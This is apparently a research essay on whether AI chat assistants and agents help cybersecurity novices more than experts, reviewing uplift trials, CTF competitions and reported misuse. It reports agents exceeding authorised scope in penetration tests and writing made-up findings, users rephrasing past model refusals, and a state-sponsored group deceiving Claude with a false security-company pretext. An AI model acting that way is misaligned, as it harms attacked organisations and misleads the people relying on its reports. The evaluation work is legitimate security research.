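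ChatGPT did not always make the evaluators' task harder. Cowgill and colleagues model the quality of a pitch as

*s* = *a* + *e* + *b* + *ε*

where *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *b* is the boost from AI and *ε* is chance. If *b* is somewhat larger for novices, the pitches bunch together and become harder to tell apart. If *b* is much larger for experts, they pull further ahead. Among writers from countries where English is not a main language, ChatGPT helped the experienced ones more, and evaluators judged them more accurately. A skilled malware analyst who writes awkward English might benefit in the same way, because AI could make existing knowledge easier to see.

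No one seems to have published a comparable test in security. In such a test, an AI model would question AI-coached novices and working professionals without being told which were which, much like Collins's imitation games. Until someone runs one, estimates of how coached novices would perform have to come from other fields, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was much weaker than today's models.

The closest real case involving technical skill is a fraud described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), in which North Korean workers used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for their government. Such workers used to train for years at North Korean universities. These workers did not seem able to write basic code or professional English without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. For them, AI seems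 to have replaced most of the training needed to sound and act like an engineer. The case shows that this is possible, but not how often it works, because Anthropic does not say how many applicants failed.

The same people did not sound like experts to Claude. In Anthropic's simulated examples of their requests, one user asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, and another asks what a smiley face means. A novice who gets coaching from one model and takes the finished question to another shows their ignorance only to the first model.

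### Whether prior work holds up better

A novice could always borrow somebody else's code, but AI can write new code for them, so searching for the original author won't expose them. Anthropic found a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet advertised working packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Darkode's members, who asked candidates what skills or products they could offer, would have had trouble telling this seller from a programmer.

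Competition results have lost value in a similar way. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, draw on published tests, their own play and three interviews. Before a university capture-the-flag competition for beginners, the organisers told them that language models were not much help. Afterwards, as an experiment, the researchers built an agent that solved 20 of the competition's challenges in under ten minutes. At another event, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file so large that the organisers had to hand it out physically, a game on a real console, and persuading the organisers to give something away.

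An online CTF result therefore shows what a team and its tools can do together, but it is weak evidence of what any one member knows. Results from supervised finals are better evidence. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and the learning of elite skills, suggests that tests without AI may restore a signal's value. Some national CTF finals ban AI and have staff walk around the room. Macaulay and colleagues report that one competitor in a British final still reached an AI feature through a search page on a locked-down laptop. The organisers caught it by inspecting network traffic.

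Public credit for finding a software flaw seems to be stronger evidence of expertise, because someone has usually checked the flaw and the credit names the finder. But Macaulay and colleagues found that AI agents can reliably spot and exploit many common types of flaw in capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are often based on real vulnerabilities. A credit still shows that the flaw exists, but the person named may be an expert or a novice who used a model to find it.

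A published paper could mislead in the same way if AI did much of the work and the author didn't fully understand it. A recorded explanation would test the author's understanding separately from the paper. But the author could rehearse it or read out a script that AI wrote, while live questions are harder to prepare for.

### Live questions

Employers have reached similar conclusions. In a survey of hiring professionals for *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% were very or extremely confident that they could distinguish AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skill in an interview. Some respondents who thought they could assess candidates well asked candidates to explain their work live, which they considered "hard to fake, even with AI assistance". *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends follow-up questions about the candidate's own decisions, because AI can easily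 produce a polished answer to a standard question but has less information to explain why a particular person chose one design over another.

The organisers of an online CTF called RitzSec used this approach on a large scale. They allowed teams to use AI in a limited way, but not to solve challenges entirely with it. Teams that wanted prizes had to submit written explanations of their solutions, and the organisers interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges. They also looked for invented flags, which AI models sometimes submit and people almost never do. They looked more closely at suspiciously fast solutions but did not ban teams for speed alone. They banned about a hundred teams in total.

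A chat with an AI model lacks most of what made this work. The organisers had written the challenges, so they knew what a real solver would have noticed, and they could compare a team's answers with its submissions. An AI model usually knows nothing about a user's system except what the user has typed, and it can't see who is answering its follow-up questions. A novice can pass those questions to a second model and paste back the replies. The delay may not give the novice away, since players in the university CTF typically passed results back within 23 seconds, and an expert might well take longer to think.

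A follow-up question helps distinguish an expert from a novice only if answering it takes the novice more effort. If an expert spends half a unit of effort answering each question and a novice spends half a unit relaying it to an AI, ten questions take each of them 5 units and don't tell them apart. The questions also delay a defender who may be under attack. Interviews by people are vulnerable too, since Anthropic lists live help during coding assessments among the ways the North Korean workers used AI.

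The AI model could ask the user to change a setting and report what happens. A second model helping the user can't know the result in advance, but a novice with access to the system can follow the instruction as well as an expert can. The answer therefore mostly proves that the user has access, which an intruder may have too.

Trying to detect AI writing is no better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on whether people can recognise AI-made content, includes a study in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones, where guessing would get half right. Even perfect detection wouldn't show whether the writer is an expert, because plenty of real experts use AI to write their messages.

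Live questioning also works only if the examiner is demanding, and AI models tend to be lenient. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI and expert ratings of research ideas. No model's ratings correlated with the experts' above 0.35 on any measure. Experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything as acceptable. If models judge people's answers the same way, an AI examiner would pass many novices even without a coach.

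*Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that sorted 246 people into four levels, from novice to expert, and asked deeper questions of those who seemed to know more. The researchers compared its classifications with the participants' ratings of themselves. That is a reasonable check when nobody gains by exaggerating, but it does not test whether the interviewer could catch someone pretending to be an expert.

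The case for live questioning is strong when the examiner can watch the person or already knows the work in detail. In an ordinary text chat, it will catch careless imitators and people whose AI coach makes mistakes, and the second group will shrink as models improve.

### Novices who learn

Some novices will sound like experts because AI has taught them the subject. Suppose AI teaching reduces the effort of learning the material from 40 units to 8. Learning it is then worthwhile even for a single request worth 10 units of effort, and the novice can use the knowledge again in later requests. An AI model that takes this person for an expert is right, because they have learned the material. That is a good result if the person is a student defender, but if they are an attacker, the prospect of fuller help has given them a reason to become more capable.

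AI can teach some expert habits quickly. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model conversations showing how novice and expert maths tutors responded to children's mistakes. The model turned the experts' behaviour into a short list of steps. People who had never tutored maths read the steps, saw examples and wrote replies to five mistakes. Their replies came closer to the experts' standard than those of novices given guidance based on interviews with expert tutors. Experts often can't explain everything they do, and the model seems to have picked up some of what they left out.

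Writing five short replies to schoolchildren is very different from reverse engineering, and Cho and colleagues tested people straight after the training, so we can't tell how much they would remember a month later. Collins and Evans suggest that a person's command of the language of a practice also goes stale or becomes distorted without continuing contact with practitioners. We don't know whether long conversations with an AI model could provide that contact.

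Two CTF players in Macaulay and colleagues' study show that AI can help some people learn but lead others to skip learning. One newcomer was stuck on a challenge that accepted only printable characters. An AI assistant named the type of problem and suggested a general approach, and the player kept working on a challenge they would probably have abandoned otherwise. A more experienced player had planned to learn cryptography but never did, because they found that the model could do it all.

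The difference between them matters most when the AI is wrong. In an exercise on tracing a ship's movements, an assistant confidently gave an incorrect route. The player calculated the distances by hand from the raw data and found that the route was impossible. Someone who had only learned to pass on the assistant's answers would have submitted it.

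## Whether novices gain more than experts from chat assistants

The player could catch the assistant's mistake about the ship because they knew how to work out the distances without help. Skill therefore reduces uplift by leaving the assistant less to add, but also increases it by helping people make better use of its help.

Both effects fit into a simple formula for one step of a task. Let *k* be the chance that a person would get the step right alone. Let *g* be the chance that the assistant rescues someone who would have failed, and *h* the chance that it misleads someone who would have succeeded. Then

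U = (1 − *k*)*g* − *kh*

Suppose *g* is 40% and *h* is 10% for everyone. A novice who gets the step right 20% of the time alone gains 30 percentage points, because the assistant rescues 32 attempts in 100 and spoils 2. An expert who gets it right 80% of the time alone gains nothing, because the assistant rescues 8 attempts in 100 and spoils 8.

But *g* and *h* probably depend on skill. An expert can describe the problem more exactly, as stronger players did in the CTF that Tang and colleagues studied. An expert is also more likely to notice a wrong answer. If *g* is 60% and *h* is 2% for the expert, and *g* is 10% and *h* is 20% for the novice, the expert gains about 10 points and the novice gains only 4.

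The length of the attack also matters because an attacker usually has to get every step right. Suppose the assistant never misleads anyone and turns 40% of the steps a user would have failed into successes. A novice's chance of success on each step would rise from 50% to 70%, and an expert's from 80% to 88%.

| Steps in the attack | Novice's chance of completing it | Novice's gain | Expert's chance of completing it | Expert's gain |
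|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 70% | 20 points | 80% → 88% | 8 points |
| 5 | 3% → 17% | 14 points | 33% → 53% | 20 points |
| 10 | 0.1% → 3% | 3 points | 11% → 28% | 17 points |

The novice gains more on a single step, but the expert gains more on the longer attacks. Two trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same people and the same assistant, just because one set a longer exercise. (The calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and that success on one has no bearing on the next.)

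### Trials of simulated attacks

Meta ran an early trial of this kind with its Llama 3 405B model, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 31 security experts and 31 novices, all volunteers from inside the company. They attempted one hacking challenge with ordinary internet access, then a second of similar difficulty with the internet and the model as a chat assistant. Neither group improved significantly, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model.

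Wan and colleagues saw marginal benefits for novices, but they warned that success rates varied so much between people that the trial could detect only large effects. All participants used the model on their second challenge, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a larger trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave AI tools to a randomly chosen half of 157 participants and compared them with the other half, who had none. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack. The researchers compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

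On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, which is consistent with the premise that novices gain more. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI, so those results can't show who gained more.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than an equal boost on every question. Technical participants presumably needed less of either. For real attacks, this would mean that chat assistants in 2025 were better at helping people start hacking than at making beginners into competent intruders. The researchers recommend that AI companies concentrate on not enabling new attackers, and that company security teams prepare for attackers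 who persist for longer.

AI also seemed to make people faster. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not statistically significant. Some of the novices who finished with AI would have failed without it. If they were slower than the others, the 2.2 figure understates how much AI sped up the stronger novices.

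Counting speed as well as success rate can change who gains more. Suppose that, without AI, a technical attacker has time for ten attempts a month and succeeds in 80% of them, while a novice has time for five and succeeds in 10%. These starting figures are invented, but the changes with AI come from the trial. With AI, the technical attacker makes 14 attempts at 85% and succeeds about 12 times, up from 8. The novice makes 11 attempts at 28% and succeeds about 3 times, up from 0.5. The technical attacker gains roughly four successes a month and the novice between two and three, even though the novice's success rate and speed both improve more.

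Safety restrictions also complicate the comparison. Half of the trial's participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups to get past the refusal. A less restricted model might have produced larger gains. It might also have changed the gap between novices and technical participants, if one group was better at rephrasing refused requests.

Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and the difference between two uplifts is harder to measure than either uplift. A rough example would divide 157 people equally among four groups (novices and technical participants, each with and without AI) and use the same invented starting rates of 10% and 80%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, would run from 1 to 35 points for the novices' gain and from −12 to 22 for the technical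 group's. For the 13-point difference between the gains, it would run from −11 to 37. A trial of this size could easily show novices gaining 13 points more even if the two groups gained the same, or if the technical group gained slightly more.

The technical participants were also less skilled than the experts in the premise. The AI Security Institute wanted to study attackers below the level of expert offensive researchers, so the trial compared people with little skill to people with some. If the technical group showed no gain, we could infer little about experienced intruders.

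### Reverse engineering with and without a language model

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) compared novices and experts more directly in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They recruited 24 self-described novices at reverse engineering and 24 self-described experts. Each participant studied two compiled programs of similar difficulty and could use a language model on one of them, chosen at random. For each program, participants explained in writing how to obtain the secret it protected. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The researchers divided this score by the minutes taken to get an "understanding rate".

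Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it. The researchers report a 98.55% rise, which must come from unrounded rates, since the rounded ones give 75%. Experts improved marginally, but the change was not significant. The rates of novices with the model did not differ significantly from those of experts with or without it.

Basque and colleagues also give a figure of 0.06 for novices working without the model, but 0.04 appears to be the right one. The passage with the 0.06 also gives average scores of 3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts, which match the averages over all sessions, with and without the model. (Novices averaged 3.79 on one program and 2.46 on the other, which gives 3.12 or 3.13, depending on rounding.) So the 0.06 probably combines both kinds of session too, which would explain why it falls between 0.04 and 0.07. The expert rate of 0.08 in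 the same passage probably combines them as well.

A higher understanding rate doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of finishing the job, because participants could stop whenever they felt satisfied. Someone who scored 2 in 20 minutes had a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who solved the whole problem and scored 8 in 100 minutes had a rate of 0.08. The measure suits a defender who has to sort through many suspicious files quickly, but the slower person's result is more useful to an attacker who needs every detail to break in.

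The model also did not bring every novice up to expert level. When the researchers ranked people by points per minute on the program where they had the model, the top ten were five novices and five experts. The bottom ten were one expert and nine novices, more than a third of all the novices in the study. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02.

#### Why the experts changed so little

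Experts with the model were no faster on average than experts without it, because they were faster on some functions (self-contained pieces of a program) and slower on others. They worked more than twice as fast on four functions that used well-known algorithms, such as a standard way of encoding data. They took more than three times as long on two functions that the researchers had designed specially. Basque and colleagues think the experts let the model recognize the familiar algorithms and put more effort into the unusual code.

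False alarms account for some of the losses. Three people reported a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets data spill into neighbouring memory, in a program that did not have one. The model had suggested it to all three, in different functions, and they spent far longer than average on those functions. People who more often asked the model to look for vulnerabilities tended to score lower. That could be because the answers misled them, or because people who were already stuck asked more often. Novices could be sceptical too. One decided after trying the feature that "I was better off searching for the vulnerability myself".

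Overall, though, the model did not make mistakes more common. Twenty of the 96 written explanations contained at least one misunderstanding, and ten of those came from people who had used the model.

The study's design may have reduced the experts' advantage by giving them little chance to use their skill at phrasing questions. Participants sent 1,517 requests to the model, but only 75 went through an open chat box. For the rest, they clicked a menu option such as "summarise this function", and the software sent a prompt written by the researchers. This may also be why experience with language models did not predict better results here, although it did in the CTF that Tang and colleagues studied, where players wrote their own prompts.

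Choosing what to ask about still seemed to matter. The ten best performers asked about the same function half as often as the ten worst (1.7 requests against 3.4) and relied on the model less for long functions. Nine of the ten best made all their requests about a function the first time they looked at it. These habits may have helped them, or people who understand the code quickly may just work this way.

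"Novice" also meant something different here. The novices reported an average of two years of reverse-engineering experience, and the experts six. Basque and colleagues recruited mainly through professional contacts and sought people who had already used language models for this work. Many of their novices might have counted as technical participants in RAND's trial. The group that doubled its rate had some training, so the result may not hold for complete beginners, who may not know what a compiled program is.

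Some experts thought the model had helped them more than the measurements showed. In a survey afterwards, several praised features that had made no measurable difference to their performance. An expert's belief that AI has made them faster is therefore weak evidence of uplift.

### Why "no significant change" does not mean no gain

A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Small trials often fail to produce a significant result even when the effect is real. Basque and colleagues compared 24 expert sessions with the model and 24 without it. If the model raised the experts' rate by half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call a moderate effect, a comparison of that size would give a significant result only about 40% of the time. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt a very large gain among experts, but it could easily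 have missed a moderate one.

Another limitation is that Basque and colleagues tested each group separately. They found that one gain was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't show that novices gained more than experts. Suppose novices gained 10 points and experts gained 8, each with a margin of error of 9. Only the novices' gain would be significant, though the gains differ by just 2 points. To show that skill matters, researchers have to test the difference between the gains.

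*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. This was a null result, but the confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

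The result is more informative in percentage points, because even 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6% is only about 17%, a gain of about 11 points. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial's organisers took the result as some reassurance that there was no large effect.

The group with models did better on partial progress, however. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without reached each step but one. In growing cells, the task where the models seemed most useful, 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Counting only people who finish can miss help with earlier stages, and RAND's trial had the same problem on its harder chains.

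### Why two biology trials disagreed

Novices gained much more in the other biology trial, where they answered questions and solved problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

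The novices beat the experts, but the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. With AI, the experts might have improved as much as the novices or more, so the result does not show that novices gain more. The trial's two groups of participants were also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the longer tasks.

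Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the results differ only partly because a chat assistant can supply facts but not practical skill. They re-examined the laboratory trial's records for one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them, a choice that needed no practical skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many had asked for several pieces, of which only some were right.

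Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and they answered poorly written questions badly. In the formula, novices had a low *g* because they asked badly, and they couldn't recognise errors that an experienced biologist might have caught.

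Hacking resembles the computer trial because it doesn't require manual dexterity. But it also resembles the laboratory work, because an attack is a long sequence of steps and one wrong choice can stop it. RAND's results fit the laboratory comparison: AI gave some help on the easy attack chain, but there were almost no completions on the hard ones.

Neither biology trial measured what AI added for experts. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience changed the models' effect on participants' attempts to grow cells, and found no significant evidence that it did. But 84% of their participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the check mostly compared novices with slightly more experienced novices.

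### How well the evidence supports the premise

All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier.

| Trial | When it took place | Models | Most skilled people who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | By July 2024 | Llama 3 405B | Security experts at Meta |
| Basque and colleagues | 2024–2025 | GPT-4o by default; also GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro | Reverse engineers with six years' experience on average |
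| Aguirre and colleagues | September 2025 to January 2026 | Several, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Technical participants, some with a security background |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 2025 | Several, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 | Novices in biology |
| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Novices in biology |

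All three security trials lean towards larger gains for the less skilled group. If skill made no difference, three independent trials would all lean that way about one time in eight, so their agreement is only weak evidence. Experts also have less room to improve on easy tasks. Together, these points make it more likely than not that novices gain more than experts on short exercises that a competent person can usually complete.

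These trials provide almost no evidence about how much expert attackers gain on difficult targets. None gave experts a task that most experts fail on their own, where an expert has the most to gain. In Basque and colleagues' study, advisers expected experts to solve each program within an hour. RAND set harder problems but did not recruit experts to attempt them.

Results with agents are a reason to be cautious about averages. In a penetration-testing trial reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people with an agent averaged 66 points and people without one averaged 27, but someone working unaided got the highest score. Experienced teams benefited most in the CTF competition covered in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, which also involved agents.

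Newer chat assistants could shift the gains towards either novices or experts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. If a model understands badly worded questions and rarely gives wrong answers, an expert's skill at asking questions and checking answers matters less, and the gains should shift towards novices. But a better model can also help experts with problems they could not solve before, and a novice may not know which of those problems to bring to it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give a current chat assistant to both beginners and experienced penetration testers, and set them targets that most of the testers could not break into alone.

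## How AI agents change who gains

With a chat assistant, the person still does the hacking, and a novice can fail even when the model's advice is correct. An agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to try next, so the user may only have to state a goal. Yu and colleagues surveyed 159 people, most of them in China, who had used language models for penetration testing in the previous year. Of these, 91% mainly used some kind of agent and 9% mainly used a chat window.

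Let *a* be the chance that an agent completes a task when somebody simply gives it the goal, and *p* the person's own chance without AI. If the person takes over whenever the agent fails, and the agent's failures are unrelated to the person's, then

U = *a*(1 − *p*)

Suppose an AI agent has a 70% chance of succeeding where the person using it would have failed alone. A novice who would succeed 10% of the time alone gains 63 percentage points, and an expert who would succeed 80% of the time gains 14. With chat assistants, the chance of turning a failure into a success depended on how well the person asked questions and checked the answers. An agent that works alone has the same chance for a novice as for an expert, so the expert always gains less because they would have failed less often without it.

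That changes if the agent needs direction, because *a* then depends on who directs the agent. On a difficult target, an expert might succeed 10% of the time alone and direct the agent to success 40% of the time, for an uplift of 36 percentage points. A novice who can neither succeed alone nor direct the agent to success gains nothing.

### Success on tasks an agent can finish alone

The clearest example of AI replacing the user's skill is the agent that solved every challenge from RAND's earlier trial, each in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

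No novices took part in this retest, but the earlier trial gives a rough baseline for estimating uplift. If novices would complete the easiest attack chain 10% of the time and technical participants 80% (the same invented rates as before), an agent that always succeeds would add 90 percentage points for novices and 20 for the technical group. On the harder challenges, almost everyone had failed even with a chatbot, so both groups would gain nearly 100 points.

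A real novice would first have to install Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues expect some people to find daunting, though they can get instructions from a chatbot. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target.

The university competition that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that the person can even be the weak point. While students worked with a chat assistant, the researchers ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees and needed about a fifth of the running time. Tang and colleagues concluded that poor prompts and missing context had often held the students back more than limits in the model's reasoning.

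However, that agent was the best of 12 combinations of software and model, and the others' results varied widely. With weaker models, every software design did about equally badly. A novice who picked a combination at random might have done much worse than second place. People and agents also did not always find the same challenges hard, so a skilled user has a chance to finish what the agent cannot.

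In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models against skilled people at reverse engineering. They gave the models the two small programs from Basque and colleagues' study, scored their written explanations out of 7, and compared the results with those of the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program. Three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored well enough on both programs to statistically rule out being more than one point worse than these people.

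The same scores suggest who would gain by handing over the work. The three models averaged 6.7 on the first program and 6.1 on the second.

| People in the earlier study | First program: own score | Gain from using the agent's answer | Second program: own score | Gain from using the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Middle 28 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Bottom ten | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

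On these tasks, the best performers gain almost nothing in understanding and the weakest gain most. The calculation assumes that everyone submits the agent's explanation unchanged. It may also understate what the agents added, because the earlier study gave each participant a language model's help on one of the two programs, and some of the top ten probably had that help.

Choosing a model still takes some knowledge. The other six models performed much less consistently, and 17 of their attempts scored zero. In 12 of those, the agent barely looked at the program and then wrote a full report of made-up findings. An experienced analyst would probably notice that the findings were made up, but a novice might not.

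Experts can also get more out of a weak model. Gemma 4, which can run on a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 on the first program when it had to fetch the code piece by piece. It averaged 6.8 when Doria and colleagues gave it a readable reconstruction of the whole program at once. Someone who knows how to prepare the code could therefore match the best people with a small model on their own machine, at least on that program.

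Both programs were small, but much real software is larger. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that, depending on the type of program, the reconstructed code for 2% to 39% of them would not fit in even a million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Someone or something has to decide which parts of those programs to read.

### Success when the agent needs direction

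Yu and colleagues gave people a harder task, attacking a simulated company network in eight hours. They matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model. The tester with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 testers broke into the outer part of the network, but only 13 of the 20 with the agent and 3 of the 20 without it reached the internal part. If we ignore the pairing, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 1,000.

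All of these people had at least worked on practical projects, and 13 in each group had a record of sustained or extensive penetration testing. Yu and colleagues do not give separate results for each level of experience, but their totals are enough to calculate the minimum advantage that the agent's users had among the more experienced testers. Even if all seven of the less experienced testers with the agent got inside, at least 6 of the 13 more experienced ones must have done so too. Without the agent, at most 3 of the 13 did. The advantage was therefore at least 23 percentage points, and it was probably larger, because this figure assumes the least favourable split.

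This partly fills the gap that the chat-assistant trials left, since most of the experienced people here could not fully break into the target alone. Experts can gain a great deal on such a target. We still can't tell whether they gained more than the less experienced testers, because the same totals are consistent with almost any result for that group.

When the researchers ran the agent without a human, it found 22 flaws and scored 76 points, more than the average of 66 for the people who used it, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on an application that gave it no way in. One tester's agent stalled on the same application but got in after the tester moved it to another. A novice who left the agent to run by itself would presumably have ended up with a long list of flaws and no access to the internal network.

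Some of the help people gave needed little expertise, and a stubborn novice could give it too. In one case, the agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and the agent later got inside. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher. Two testers used about the same amount of computing, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Good direction may explain the difference, but an agent that is making progress also gives its user more to respond to.

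The agent also made professional work riskier. Fifteen of the 20 testers who used it went beyond the systems they had permission to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without it. A professional who did this in a paid test could break the contract or the law. Criminals already work without permission, so this fault harms attackers much less than defenders.

### Speed

For people who could already do a job themselves, much of the benefit of using an agent is the time saved. In Doria and colleagues' comparison, the three best agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people took 75 minutes on one program and 47 on the other. An expert who gave the 75-minute program to an agent and spent 20 minutes checking the answer would finish in less than half the time, but would not get a better score.

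Defenders have to do more checking of an agent's findings than attackers do. In Yu and colleagues' trial, testers with an AI agent submitted 411 possible findings, compared with 139 from testers without one. The researchers rejected about a quarter of the findings from the first group and about a fifth from the second. A false finding wastes the time of whoever has to fix the system, while an attacker usually finds out whether an intrusion works by trying it.

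The largest comparison of speed comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and training. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 120 teams with agents and 958 without competed for three days on 36 challenges.

| Teams with agents, relative to teams without | All teams | Top teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of challenges solved | 3.2 times as high | 1.7 times as high |
| Work completed in the same time | up to 1.4 times as much | up to 4.1 times as much |

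The top teams gained less than teams in general in the share of challenges solved, but far more in speed. The two figures for the top teams are hard to reconcile unless the speed figure covers only the time spent on challenges they solved. Low-ranked teams with agents sometimes solved more challenges than similar teams without them, but the weakest were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

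These results are not enough to support the headline conclusion that agents boost experts and hinder beginners. Teams chose whether to use an agent, so teams with and without agents may have differed from the start. Hack The Box also appears to have sorted teams by how well they did in the competition, so the results describe successful and unsuccessful teams better than they describe experts and novices. A team of beginners whose agent solved many challenges would then count as elite, and a skilled team with a badly chosen agent might count as weak.

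Even so, the claim that experts gain least does not hold for speed, which is their main benefit on tasks they can already do. A novice who could never finish the task has no earlier time to improve on. Speed can also decide whether an attack succeeds, because defenders are trying to repair the same flaws first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

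### Scale

An attacker can use the time saved to go after more victims. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude agents against about 30 targets. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) reviews the case sceptically. People in the group chose the targets and built the system that ran the agents. They also deceived Claude by saying it was working for a security company, a version of the false job title. By Anthropic's account, AI then did 80% to 90% of the work, but it succeeded in only "a small number" of cases.

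If those percentages reflect working hours, the same people could attack five to ten times as many organisations as before. Other researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical details that would let them check its account. If the account is accurate, the case is good evidence that agents let a capable group operate on a larger scale. We can infer little from it about novices, because this group had to build its own system first.

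Maschmeyer objects that doing more work faster does not necessarily produce better results. The agents relied almost entirely on known tools, which a well-equipped defender can detect, and they sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were already public. A group that needed to get into one particular organisation would most likely have failed.

How much this objection matters depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a group can attack 3 organisations by hand, with a 50% chance of getting into each, or 30 organisations with agents, with a 10% chance each. It can expect 1.5 successes by hand and 3 with agents. A criminal gang that will take any victim's money would double its expected successes by using agents. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files would cut its chance of getting in from 50% to 10%. But the agency can still attack that ministry by hand and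 use agents elsewhere, so having agents only hurts it if it uses them on the ministry instead.

The high failure rate is also hard to interpret because we don't know how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into by hand, or whether it would have had time to try them all.

Maschmeyer argues that less capable attackers gain the most from AI. In a later case, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, guiding the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, another group had stolen more than 15 times as much data from the same government without AI. The AI-assisted theft was therefore not unusually large, but the comparison doesn't show how much the small group could have done without AI.

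British officials expect scale to matter more than new methods. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will increase hostile actors' speed, scale and efficiency. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November 2026 that attackers can now exploit long-neglected flaws on a once unimaginable scale. But Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws discovered.

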